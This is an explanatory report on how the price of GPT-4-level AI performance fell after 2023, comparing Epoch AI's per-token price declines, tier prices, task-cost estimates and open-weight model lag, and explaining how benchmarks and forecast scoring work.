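# How fast AI capabilities get cheaper and spread: GPT-4-level prices, DeepSeek-R1 and the forecasts they tested

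## How price at fixed capability and model lag are defined

The price of using an AI language model of a given ability has fallen steeply since 2023. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the field, estimates that it fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the ability chosen. Over the same period, models that anyone can download have trailed the best models that companies keep on their own servers by months. The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Together, the two trends determine how long a new AI capability stays expensive and controlled by a few, and a number of people have published forecasts of them. It is hard to settle whether those forecasts were too slow, because "the price of AI" and "the gap" between downloadable models and the best ones each have several meanings, and a forecast can be badly wrong under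 one meaning but about right under another.

### What a provider sells

Companies such as OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, let customers' software send text to their models over the internet through an API. They charge by the token, a chunk of text that may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that a token of English is about four characters or three quarters of a word, so 100 tokens are about 75 words. Models split the same text differently, so a million tokens can cover slightly more or less writing on one model than on another.

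Input tokens are what the customer sends, including the question and any attached documents, and output tokens are what the model writes. Providers price them separately because each output token takes more machine time. A model can process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, but it writes its answer one token at a time, with a new pass through the network for each. The proportions customers need also vary widely, from nearly all input for summarizing a contract to nearly all output for writing a short story.

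Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer. OpenAI charges for that working at the output rate, even though the customer does not see it as part of the answer, so a two-line answer can be billed as thousands of tokens.

To compare models with a single number, analysts blend the input and output prices into a weighted average. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it charged $0.03 per thousand input tokens and $0.06 per thousand output tokens, or $30 and $60 per million. Epoch AI lists the model at $37.50 per million, which matches a blend of three parts input to one part output ((3 × 30 + 60) / 4). With the proportions reversed, the figure would be $52.50. The blend is a convention, and it suits question-answering over documents better than it suits reasoning models, which can produce far more output than they take in. Per-token prices in this report are blends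 of this kind unless labelled otherwise.

### Why GPT-4 became the yardstick

GPT-4, which took text and images as input and produced text, was OpenAI's flagship model when it launched on March 14, 2023. OpenAI reported that it scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, compared with around the bottom 10% for its predecessor, GPT-3.5, and that it considerably outperformed existing language models on standard tests. This put it clearly at the frontier, meaning the best publicly available performance at a given date. OpenAI also published its price and test scores on the first day, and a baseline needs both. "GPT-4 level" then became shorthand for a standard of ability, though the term doesn't specify which test is used to measure it.

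### The tests

MMLU, short for Massive Multitask Language Understanding, is a multiple-choice exam. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues collected its 15,908 questions for *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average. The largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9%, and the team estimated, partly by educated guess, that experts would score 89.8%. GPT-4 scored 86%.

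GPQA Diamond is a harder and much smaller exam: 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, picked from a set of 448. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), a question qualified only if two experts both answered it correctly and most skilled non-experts, with the web at their disposal, got it wrong. People often quote human scores of 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts, and Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, from a firm that tests and prices models independently, attaches them to the 198 questions. They belong to the full 448. (On Diamond, the two validating experts were right every time by construction.)

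The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a three-hour contest for strong high-school students, with 15 problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, according to the UK government's *AIME 2026*. Developers usually report a model's result on one year's papers. Epoch AI's *OTIS Mock AIME 2024-2025* imitates the contest with 45 problems written by students of an olympiad training program, and its scores are not interchangeable with AIME scores.

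SWE-bench Verified tests models on 500 problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the code and a report, edits the code, and succeeds if the result passes a set of hidden tests. It was the standard measure of coding ability until February 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting scores. OpenAI's reviewers had examined 138 problems that one of its models did not solve consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Every frontier model they probed could also reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts, a sign that the answers had leaked into training data. Such leaks can distort measurements of both price and lag, because a cheap or late model that has seen the answers appears to catch up sooner than it did. Scores also depend on how the models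 are tested. Those in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* rose significantly in February 2026 after Epoch upgraded the tools and token limits it gives to models.

Chatbot Arena has no answer key at all. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe a free website where a visitor types any request, reads replies from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical model then gives each AI model m a strength ξ, chosen so that the probability of m beating a rival m′ is

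1 / (1 + e^(ξ_m′ − ξ_m)).

The site publishes these strengths on a scale borrowed from chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 scores 1,186 and GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 1,106, so GPT-4 would be expected to win about 61% of the votes between them. The site, which later became LMArena, had collected over 3 million votes by the time of *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). The scores measure voters' preferences, so they reflect a model's charm as well as its correctness.

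Epoch AI finds that a benchmark tends to saturate within one to three years, after which the top models' scores cluster near full marks. By September 2026 the best result in *GPQA Diamond* from Vals AI, another independent tester, was 95.45%, and Vals AI had stopped running the test on new models. A comparison that spans several years therefore needs a way to link old tests to new ones.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, is an attempt at that. Epoch AI builds it from 41 benchmarks, with a method set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that borrows from educational testing, where examiners have long had to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI assigns each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, then fits all of them at once so that

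expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how fast the score rises from there. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21, so a model at 150 should score 59% on the first and 72% on the second. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. Only differences between capability scores are meaningful, and they can shift a little as new results come in, because each refit re-estimates every model.

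### Four prices that people confuse

A newspaper report that "AI is getting cheaper" could refer to any of four quantities.

The price of the newest model is what a provider charges for its current best model. The price of a product tier is what the provider charges for its small, medium or large offering, whichever model currently fills that tier. Du (2026) measures prices by tier in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* and finds that the price of economy models halves every 1.10 years, so it falls by slightly less than half each year.

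Epoch AI's far larger figures for price decline are based on the price of a fixed score. Epoch AI takes a threshold model, such as GPT-4 with its 86% on MMLU, and looks for cheaper models that score at least as well. This method excludes any model that scores below 86%, however cheap, and gives no extra credit for higher scores. Tier prices miss most of this decline because a developer can improve the model in a tier without changing the tier's price.

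The last measure is task cost, which is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens a model uses to finish a task. To capture both factors, *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracks the price of running a whole benchmark. It also notes that much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks came only from using more expensive models.

The four measures can differ widely, as an invented company shows. In its first year, it sells a flagship model, Heron, at $10 per million tokens, with a score of 70 on a test, and a small model, Wren, at $1 with a score of 50. In the second year, it launches Heron 2 at $15, with a score of 90, and replaces Wren with Wren 2, which still sells at $1 but scores 70. Wren 2 reaches that score by reasoning at length, using 20,000 tokens on a task that took the original Heron 1,000.

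| Quantity | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest flagship, per million tokens | $10 | $15 | up by half |
| Small tier, per million tokens | $1 | $1 | none |
| Cheapest model scoring 70, per million tokens | $10 | $1 | down tenfold |
| One task, for a customer who moves from Heron to Wren 2 | 1 cent | 2 cents | doubled |

All four rows describe the same company in the same year. A forecaster who predicted in year 1 that "prices will fall by half" would look too cautious on the third row and too optimistic on the others.

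The price of a particular model is yet another measure, and it may never change. In 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-4* page still listed the model at $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, while GPT-4o mini was listed at $0.15 per million input tokens.

Even with the third quantity settled, the result depends heavily on the choice of test. HumanEval asks models to write short Python functions, and GPT-4 scored 67% on it in Epoch AI's data. Three months after GPT-4's launch, an updated GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 71%, so by that test OpenAI's weaker and far cheaper line had already reached "GPT-4 level". On MMLU, GPT-3.5 Turbo had 68% against GPT-4's 86%, and people who used both would not have called them equals. GPT-4's recorded score on a single test can also vary by source. Epoch AI records it at 33% on GPQA Diamond, while *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* reports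 39%. Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, scored 33%, so it matches GPT-4 only if Epoch AI's figure is the baseline.

### Open, closed and behind

Customers can use a closed model only through its owner's service. An open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that make it work, are public, so anyone with enough hardware can download and run it. The licence may still limit what they do with it. Licence labels in Epoch AI's data range from "unrestricted" through "restricted use" to "non-commercial".

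Lag is the time between the first closed model to reach a score and the first open-weight model to reach it. One can define a Chinese lag in the same way, between the first closed model and the first Chinese one. The two lags can differ because some Chinese models are closed, such as Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max, and some open-weight models are American, such as Meta's Llama 3.1. People often treat them as the same because many strong open-weight models come from China.

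Lag can be observed by looking backwards, as the age of the frontier that today's open models match. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an example from October 2026, when the top open-weight model on cybersecurity tests scored where the closed frontier had stood six to seven months earlier. Lag can also be predicted by looking forwards, as the time until open models match today's frontier, and this figure remains a prediction until an open model does so.

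Suppose closed models reach a score of 100 in January and 120 in July, and an open model reaches 100 in May. The lag at a score of 100 is four months. In July, if no better open model has come out, the best open model matches the best closed model from six months earlier. If an open model then reaches 120 the following March, the forward lag from July is eight months. Four, six and eight months are all correct answers to "how far behind are open models?", so a judge could call a forecast of "about six months" right or wrong depending on which measure they use.

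Lag can also be measured in points. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average open-weight lag at three months, or about 7 ECI points. If the frontier speeds up, the same number of points converts into fewer months, so the lag in months can shrink even if the difference in ability doesn't. Test scores also likely understate the lag, since Epoch AI notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them to benchmarks more aggressively. The frontier includes only public models, so the measure excludes any that laboratories have not released.

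### What would count as a forecast error

An underprediction is a forecast that put an event later than it happened, or gave it a lower probability or a smaller size than the outcome warranted. An overprediction errs the other way. Price forecasts are best compared with outcomes as ratios, so someone who expected a tenfold fall and saw a fortyfold one was off by a factor of four. The forecast and the outcome must also concern the same quantity, so a steep fall in the price of reaching a fixed score does not refute a forecast about the price of flagship models.

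Many people remember being astonished by DeepSeek-R1, but their memories are weak evidence about forecasting. People tend to remember their earlier expectations as closer to what happened than they were, and those who were not surprised had little reason to write about it. It is also rarely clear whether the surprise was about the score, the price, the speed or the nationality of the developer. A probability recorded beforehand, on a question with a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer, avoids these problems, though the question can still be a bad one.

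The usual way to grade such a probability is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecaster who gives a 20% chance that an open-weight model will match a certain closed model by the end of the year scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if it happens and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if it does not. Answering 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time, so 0.64 is a poor result, but it does not prove that 20% was a mistake, because events with a true chance of 20% still happen one time in five. A forecaster who is right about that chance will average 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. No other answer does better on average, so forecasters have an incentive to state the probability they believe.

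Squaring the difference between outcome and forecast removes its sign. A forecaster who gave 20% to something that happened and one who gave 80% to something that did not both score 0.64, though the first expected too little progress and the second too much. To detect a systematic bias, one has to check whether the signed differences, outcome minus forecast, are mostly positive or mostly negative across many questions. The questions also need to be reasonably independent. Ten questions that all depend on whether one company releases one model in January are closer to a single test than to ten.

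## The price per token of GPT-4-level performance since 2023

GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens when OpenAI launched it in March 2023. By February 2025 customers could buy a model with a higher MMLU score for $0.18, and on some other tests the price of matching GPT-4 had fallen further. The best-known measurement of this decline is a 2025 study by Epoch AI, which estimated that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year. Most of that range comes from the choice of test, starting model and length of period.

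### How Epoch AI measured the decline

Epoch AI collected language models' prices and their scores on six tests: MMLU, GPQA Diamond, HumanEval, Chatbot Arena and two sets of math problems, MATH-500 and MATH level 5. Each time a new model beat every earlier one on a test, Epoch AI used its score as a threshold. On MMLU, for example, one threshold was GPT-4's score of 86%, and another was the 87% scored by its successor, GPT-4 Turbo, eight months later.

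For each threshold, Epoch AI went through the models that scored at least that high, in order of release, and kept only those that undercut every previous one. This leaves a descending staircase of record-low prices. Epoch AI then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of those prices,

ln(price) = a − b × (time in years),

so that the price falls by a factor of e^b each year. With b = 3.7, for instance, it falls about 40-fold. A line through the logarithms fitted much better than a line through the prices themselves, which would imply the same fall in dollars every year.

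When a provider changed a model's price after release, Epoch AI counted the new price as a new observation. If an open-weight model's developer did not sell access to it, Epoch AI used the median price across the companies that did. It left out reasoning models because they write so many more tokens that comparing prices per token would make them look cheaper to use than they are. It also dropped any threshold with fewer than four record-low prices.

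The published data contain 21 of these lines, with a median price decline of 50 times per year. Epoch AI warned that the fastest declines had all occurred in the past year, so it was less clear that they would persist. When it excluded models from before January 2024, the median rose to 200 times per year, and the rates rose even for performance levels first reached before 2024. In December 2025, Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) more cautiously reported a price drop of more than tenfold at equal performance between April 2023 and March 2025.

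### GPT-4 on five tests

GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond in March 2023, at a price of $37.50 per million tokens. GPT-4 Turbo passed that score in November 2023 at $15, and Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, passed it in February 2024 at $6. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku matched GPT-4's score a week later at $0.50, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash beat it in May at $0.13. Phi 4, a small open-weight model from Microsoft, lowered the price to $0.12 in December 2024. The price fell by a factor of about 310 in 21 months. Based on those two endpoints, the annual decline was a factor of about 27 (310^(12/21)).

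Epoch AI's fitted line gives a 40-fold decline per year. The two figures differ because nearly all of the decline in Epoch's data came in the middle of the period. The price dropped 46-fold between late February and mid-May 2024, then by only one cent over the next seven months. A straight line fitted to these prices is too steep. It starts at $53 and ends at $0.08, though nobody charged either price.

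GPT-4's scores also served as thresholds on four of the other tests. The yearly rates below are calculated from the prices, dates and fitted values that Epoch AI published.

| Test | GPT-4's score | Cheapest match by early 2025 | Price | Total fall | Per year, from endpoints | Per year, from fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 86% | Gemini 2.0 Flash, February 2025 | $0.18 | 208× | 17× | 16× |
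| GPQA Diamond | 33% | Phi 4, December 2024 | $0.12 | 312× | 27× | 40× |
| MATH level 5 (June 2023 version of GPT-4) | 23% | Phi 4, December 2024 | $0.12 | 312× | 46× | 73× |
| Chatbot Arena | 1,186 | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, October 2024 | $0.07 | 536× | 56× | 77× |
| HumanEval | 67% | Llama 3.1 8B, July 2024 | $0.10 | 375× | 78× | 37× |

With the same starting model, the price decline therefore ranges from 16-fold to 78-fold per year. Much of the variation comes from how well GPT-4 did on each test. Its 86% on MMLU was close to the top of the scale, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, released nearly two years later, scored only 88%. Small models struggled to score that high. GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI sold for $0.26 from July 2024, beat GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, HumanEval and Chatbot Arena but fell short on MMLU. The price of matching GPT-4 on MMLU therefore stayed above $2 until Gemini 2.0 Flash was released.

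On GPQA Diamond, by contrast, GPT-4's score was easy to match. It was 33%, only eight points above the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, and cheap models reached it early.

The length of the period also affects how fast the price appears to fall. The HumanEval line ends after 16 months, with Llama 3.1 8B, while the MMLU line ends after 23 months, with Gemini 2.0 Flash, so a similar total fall looks much faster on HumanEval.

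### How far to trust the rates

Each line rests on only four to nine points. Refitting the GPQA Diamond line without Phi 4 raises the rate of price decline at GPT-4's level from about 40 times per year to about 75. Refitting the MMLU line without Gemini 2.0 Flash lowers it from 16 to 7. Because removing one model can roughly double or halve a rate, even the first digit of these rates is uncertain, and the second is meaningless.

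The 900-fold figure is the least robust. It comes from the price of matching GPT-4o's score of 53% on GPQA Diamond, which fell from $7.50 in May 2024 to $0.12 in December, with two models in between. The regression converts this roughly 60-fold fall over seven months into a yearly rate, but no price in the study fell 900-fold in a year. The slowest decline, 9-fold per year, is for matching GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on MMLU and covers 19 months.

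The 21 lines also share most of their data. Their 119 points come from only 36 distinct price observations, and Phi 4 is the last point on nine of the lines. If Phi 4's scores overstate its general ability, those nine lines overstate how fast prices fell.

There is some sign that they do. Phi 4 matched or beat GPT-4 on four of the five tests in the table, including Chatbot Arena, but scored lower on MMLU. Mistral NeMo, a small open-weight model, is a more extreme case. It reached GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond and beat it on HumanEval, but did worse than GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU. A customer could have replaced GPT-4 with NeMo for writing short Python functions, but would have noticed the difference in tasks that needed broad general knowledge.

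Measurement error is a smaller problem. Epoch AI's GPQA Diamond scores have a standard error of about three points, so Claude 3 Haiku's 33% doesn't reliably show that it matches GPT-4. But Phi 4 scored 53%, too far above GPT-4 for measurement error to plausibly explain the gap.

Leaked test questions are more worrying, because they can make prices seem to fall faster than they did. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, looked for leaks in the benchmarks that anchor a broader price index. Six of the nine benchmarks that Zhu could test behaved differently for newer and older models in a way consistent with leaks. Excluding those six barely changed the ranking of models, but it cut the estimated yearly price decline from 59% to 32% under one statistical treatment and from 40% to 29% under another.

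Epoch AI chose its thresholds with hindsight. It used a fixed rule, which protects against cherry-picking, but the rule still favors steep declines. Each line starts with a record-breaking model, which tends to be expensive, and the four-point minimum excludes any score for which the lowest price has not fallen at least three times. The lines also can't rise, because they track record lows. If a provider raises the price of the cheapest model or withdraws it, the line doesn't change, so this method would not detect a rise in what customers have to pay.

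Even allowing for these objections, the price of matching GPT-4 fell more than 200-fold in under two years on every test in the table. But the objections are a reason not to treat 40 or 50 times per year as the rate at which AI gets cheaper, because the data cover a burst of price cuts, mostly in 2024.

### What happens when price defines the category

Du finds much slower price declines in the same market. The paper classes models as economy if they cost less than $0.50 per million input tokens, middle if they cost $0.50 to $5, and flagship if they cost more. Prices have a half-life of 1.10 years in the economy tier and 1.55 years in the middle tier. They therefore fall by factors of 1.9 and 1.6 per year, compared with Epoch AI's median of 50.

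The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Du's figures show what a customer pays for the current mid-priced model, however much better it gets, while Epoch AI's show what a customer pays by always switching to the cheapest model that matches GPT-4's scores.

Du's paper also estimates the fall in costs for that second customer. With quality held constant on a rough composite score from 0 to 100, costs fell by 99.3% between early 2023 and late 2025, which is about 140-fold, or roughly sixfold per year. This estimate and the 1.9 figure come from the same author and cover much of the same market.

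The tiers have problems of their own. Because price defines them, a middle model that becomes cheap enough turns into an economy model, and its price cut disappears from the middle tier's record. Applied strictly, the definition would prevent the middle tier from ever showing more than a tenfold fall. Du does not apply it strictly. The paper's example of a middle-tier path starts with GPT-4 at $30 per million input tokens, which the definition classes as a flagship, and ends with GPT-4.1 at $2 in April 2025. (That path is a decline of 3.7 times per year, more than twice as fast as the tier it is supposed to represent.)

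The fits are also loose. Time accounts for only 19% of the variation in log price across the economy tier's 23 records, and for 31% across the middle tier's 25.

For flagships the figure is 3%, so there is hardly any trend, and later prices are consistent with this. GPT-5.5, OpenAI's flagship in the spring of 2026, cost $11.25 per million tokens. According to Willison (2026), a programmer who records model prices on his blog, GPT-6 Astra then cost $10 for input and $50 for output, a blend of $20, and GPT-6.2 Astra cost $16 in November. That is less than half the price of GPT-4, but OpenAI's best model was more expensive at the end of 2026 than in the spring.

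Any measure based on list prices depends heavily on which model is used as the endpoint. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compares the $60 per million input tokens that OpenAI charged for GPT-3 in 2020 with the $1 it charged for GPT-5.6 Luna, its smallest new model, at launch in 2026. That is a 60-fold fall, or about twofold per year. On July 30, only weeks after the launch, OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%, which made the fall 300-fold.

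### GPT-4-level prices in 2026

The cheapest models that match GPT-4 on a single test have kept getting cheaper, but much more slowly. In June 2026, veprompts' *LLM Pricing Trends* (2026), an anonymous price tracker, listed both Mistral NeMo and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B at $0.02 per million input tokens and $0.03 per million output tokens. That is a blended price of $0.0225 per million tokens (about 750,000 words). NeMo scores higher than GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, and Llama 3.1 8B equals it on HumanEval.

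NeMo's price is just under a fifth of the $0.12 that Phi 4 cost 18 months earlier, in December 2024, which is a fall of about threefold per year. On HumanEval, the price has fallen more slowly since July 2024, by a little over twofold per year. Some of this may come from the change of source, since the tracker lists one price per model while Epoch AI used the developer's own price or a median across hosts.

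The decline has slowed. If the price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond had kept falling 40-fold per year after Phi 4, it would have been about 0.05 cents per million tokens by June 2026. The price on the tracker was nearly 50 times higher. Even the cheapest model listed, Ling-2.6-flash, cost 1.5 cents. Epoch AI had not predicted that the trend would continue, and its warning about the recent declines was justified.

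The best starting point for pricing a model that matches GPT-4 across the board, including on MMLU, is the $0.18 that Google charged for Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. Prices for the large developers' small models then departed unexpectedly from their earlier trend, as the table of blended prices shows.

| Model | Developer | When | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | OpenAI | July 2024 | $0.26 |
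| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google | February 2025 | $0.18 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, at launch | OpenAI | Summer 2026 | $2.25 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | July 2026 | $2.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Google | July 2026 | $0.56 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, after the cut | OpenAI | July 30, 2026 | $0.45 |
| GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5, Muse Ember | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta | November 2026 | $0.20 |

In July 2026, the newest small models from OpenAI and Anthropic cost more than ten times as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite cost about three times as much. The price war that Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) described in August then brought prices down again. By November, three of the largest American developers charged $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output, about what Google had charged 21 months earlier. In August, Meta had offered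 a version of its larger Muse Spark 1.2 at a lower blended price of $0.125 to customers who let it use their data.

The newer models are far better than GPT-4. For example, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Luna reached 75% on GPQA Diamond. But a customer who needs only GPT-4's general level and buys from a large developer at the standard rate pays about the same as in early 2025. Other companies may well sell open-weight models that pass 86% on MMLU for less, so $0.18 is best treated as an upper limit on the price of that level.

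Broader price indices also show a slower decline than Epoch AI's staircases. The closest comparison is Zhu's series, which tracks the price of the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability from January 2025 to July 2026. Among models better than the January 2025 median, the lowest price fell by 37% a year, or a factor of 1.6. Among models that would have ranked in the top quarter in January 2025, it fell by 57% a year, or a factor of 2.3.

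Zhu also builds a hedonic index, a method that statistical agencies use for computers and other fast-improving products. It estimates how price varies with capability across all the models on sale, then tracks how the price of a given capability changes from month to month. The index fell by about 40% a year, and in the central estimate all of the decline came in 2025. It did not fall from January to July 2026, although the margin of error allows for a modest change in either direction. The period ends just as OpenAI cut Luna's price, so the index does not cover the price war.

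A second hedonic index, in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), fell faster, by 71% a year since the start of 2024. It gives more weight to heavily used models and includes the steep declines of 2024. According to the same study, the prices of some existing models rose after customers had adopted them at promotional rates, including Gemini 2.5 Flash in July 2025 and DeepSeek V4 Flash in August 2026. Google also launched its much stronger Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon at a discount and scheduled their prices to double on December 1, 2026.

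Age probably explains part of the slowdown. Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), a later study of the cost of reaching a given score, puts the average decline at a factor of 13 per year. A Chinese technology outlet's account of that study, 爱范儿's *AI智力进入大降价时代* (2026), reports that the cost falls by about 66% a quarter when a capability is new and that the decline slows after two years. GPT-4's scores are now more than three and a half years old, and the steep declines now occur at levels of ability that no model had in 2023.

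Epoch AI's original rules would exclude some of the newest prices, because GPT-6 Luna, Haiku 5.5 and Muse Ember can reason before they answer.

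## The cost of completing a task, and why it fell

Once reasoning models spread, per-token prices became a poor guide to what customers pay for a finished task. According to the most thorough estimate of task cost, the price of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year, compared with Epoch AI's median of 50 for per-token prices. The cost of getting the best available score rose over the same period.

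### Pricing a whole benchmark

That estimate comes from *The Price of Progress*, which Gundlach and colleagues at MIT published in November 2025 and revised in March 2026. They took the cheapest provider's token prices for each model from archived copies of Artificial Analysis' website, covering April 2024 to November 2025. Epoch AI had recorded how many tokens each model used on GPQA Diamond, the OTIS Mock AIME and SWE-bench Verified. They multiplied those token counts by the prices to get the cost of running each whole test once.

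Each price change counts as a new data point. GPQA Diamond has 138 of them, from 93 models, while SWE-bench Verified has only 21, from 19 models. The team then fitted

ln(benchmark price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × (time in years),

where logit(score) = ln(score / (1 − score)). The logit stretches the scale near its ends, so that moving from 90% to 95% counts for nearly four times as much as moving from 50% to 55%. The coefficient β₂ is the one of interest. It shows how the price changes with time when the score stays the same, and a value of −1.67 means that the price falls 5.3-fold per year.

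The main results use only models on the price-performance frontier. A model is off the frontier if an earlier one scored higher and cost less to run, since a customer who cares only about price and performance would have no reason to choose it.

| Test | Fall per year, frontier models | 90% interval | Fall per year, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3× | 2.4× to 11.5× | 3.8× |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 11.7× | 5.3× to 25.9× | 7.0× |
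| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7× | 0.7× to 32× | 1.6× |

The SWE-bench Verified result is very weak evidence. Its interval includes values below 1, which would mean that prices rose, and the frontier sample has only 13 points. The result also depends on the price of cached input, which is text the provider has already processed and stored and which a coding model rereads many times. The team had no historical prices for cached input, so it used current ones.

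Restricting the sample to the frontier makes the measured decline faster, and so does excluding some price increases. Some old models became more expensive when cheap hosts dropped them, and the team left those increases out because they do not reflect changes in technology. The results therefore apply to a customer who is always willing to switch models, as do Epoch AI's record lows.

### Why other estimates are higher

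Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for finding a slower decline than Epoch AI did: they count the extra tokens that newer models use, their data start a year later, and they have almost ten times as many models per test.

Another measure of task cost fell about as fast as Epoch AI's prices, so token use cannot be the whole explanation. On WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning coding tasks, the cost of reaching a given score halved about every two months between July 2023 and August 2025. That is a 64-fold fall per year, or 33-fold to 145-fold depending on how one fits the trend line. For example, GPT-4's June 2023 version cost about $0.60 per task, and Llama 3.3 70B later matched its score for about $0.0014. The WeirdML figures use summer 2025 prices for models released up to two years earlier. This matters little for closed models, whose prices rarely change, and open-weight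 models had little influence on the trend before 2025.

The starting date probably matters more, because the MIT data miss the start of the steep price cuts of early 2024 but cover most of 2025, when prices fell more slowly.

The estimates also differ in which scores they follow. When Gundlach and colleagues sorted models into bands by GPQA Diamond score, the price fell 31-fold per year in the highest band and only 1.7-fold in the lowest. Epoch AI's lines each start from a record score, so they resemble the highest band, while a pooled regression averages over all the bands. The method also mattered in an earlier post by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, which used per-token prices of open-weight models. Following the cheapest models in each score band gave an average decline of about 12-fold per year, while a pooled regression on all the models gave only 3-fold to 4-fold.

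None of these figures accounts for failed attempts. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define the cost of a correct answer as

v = C / R,

where C is the expected cost of one attempt and R is the probability that it succeeds. A model that costs 1 cent per attempt and succeeds one time in five has a cost-of-pass of 5 cents. A model that costs 3 cents and succeeds nine times in ten has a cost-of-pass of 3.3 cents, so it is the cheaper choice. For each problem, the team takes the cheapest option available at a given date, including a human expert at an estimated market rate, and then averages over the test.

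Across ten models released between May 2024 and February 2025, this cost halved every 2.6 months on the math test MATH-500 (about a 25-fold drop per year) and every 7.1 months on the 2024 AIME (about 3-fold per year). On GPQA Diamond and several easier tests, it dropped sharply with the first few models and then leveled off.

The average counts a human expert's fee as the cost of any problem no model can solve, so it drops when a new model solves one, even if no model has become cheaper. The halving times also describe only the part of the cost above a fitted floor, and the total fell more slowly. With those reservations, the study gives good evidence that more expensive tokens can produce cheaper answers. Reasoning models lowered the final cost by 81% on the AIME and 74% on MATH-500, compared with a market without them. Small, cheap models lowered it by less than 3% on either.

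Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of a given capability falls "very roughly" 5 to 10 times per year, which is close to the MIT team's figure. It calls Epoch's earlier per-token study less than ideal evidence, because that study left out reasoning models and was probably unusually vulnerable to leaked test questions. For task cost since 2024, 5 to 10 times per year is the best-supported range, with faster declines at scores that were recently at the frontier.

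### Hardware, algorithms and competition

The price of achieving a given score falls when hardware improves, models need less computation, or sellers accept lower profit margins. The cause matters for forecasting because margins can only fall to zero.

Companies rarely publish their costs, so Gundlach and colleagues use open-weight models to remove the effect of profit margins. Competing hosts can offer the same open-weight model, so a host that charges far more than the model costs to run should lose customers, and the lowest price should stay close to the running cost.

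The price of reaching a fixed score with frontier open-weight models fell 4.6-fold per year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold on the Mock AIME. Dividing by the improvement in hardware leaves an algorithmic component of about 3-fold, which includes everything other than hardware, such as better training data. The last component, the gap between the price declines for all models and for open-weight models alone, is a rough measure of competition.

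| Component of the yearly fall | GPQA Diamond | OTIS Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| Algorithms | 3.2× | 3.3× |
| Competition | 1.2× | 2.5× |
| Product of the three | 5.3× | 11.7× |

The hardware figure contains a small error. It uses an Epoch AI estimate that performance per dollar improves by about 30% a year, which makes a fixed amount of computing 1.3 times cheaper. The calculation instead treats this as a 30% fall in cost, a factor of 1.43. Using 1.3 would raise the algorithmic component to about 3.5. That change is much smaller than the statistical uncertainty, since the 90% interval for GPQA Diamond runs from 1.5 to 6.8.

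The competition component is even less certain. On GPQA Diamond it is indistinguishable from zero, and on the Mock AIME the intervals for open-weight models and for all models overlap. A more direct sign of competition is that, among models scoring 40% to 60% on GPQA Diamond, the overall price dropped suddenly but the price of open-weight models did not.

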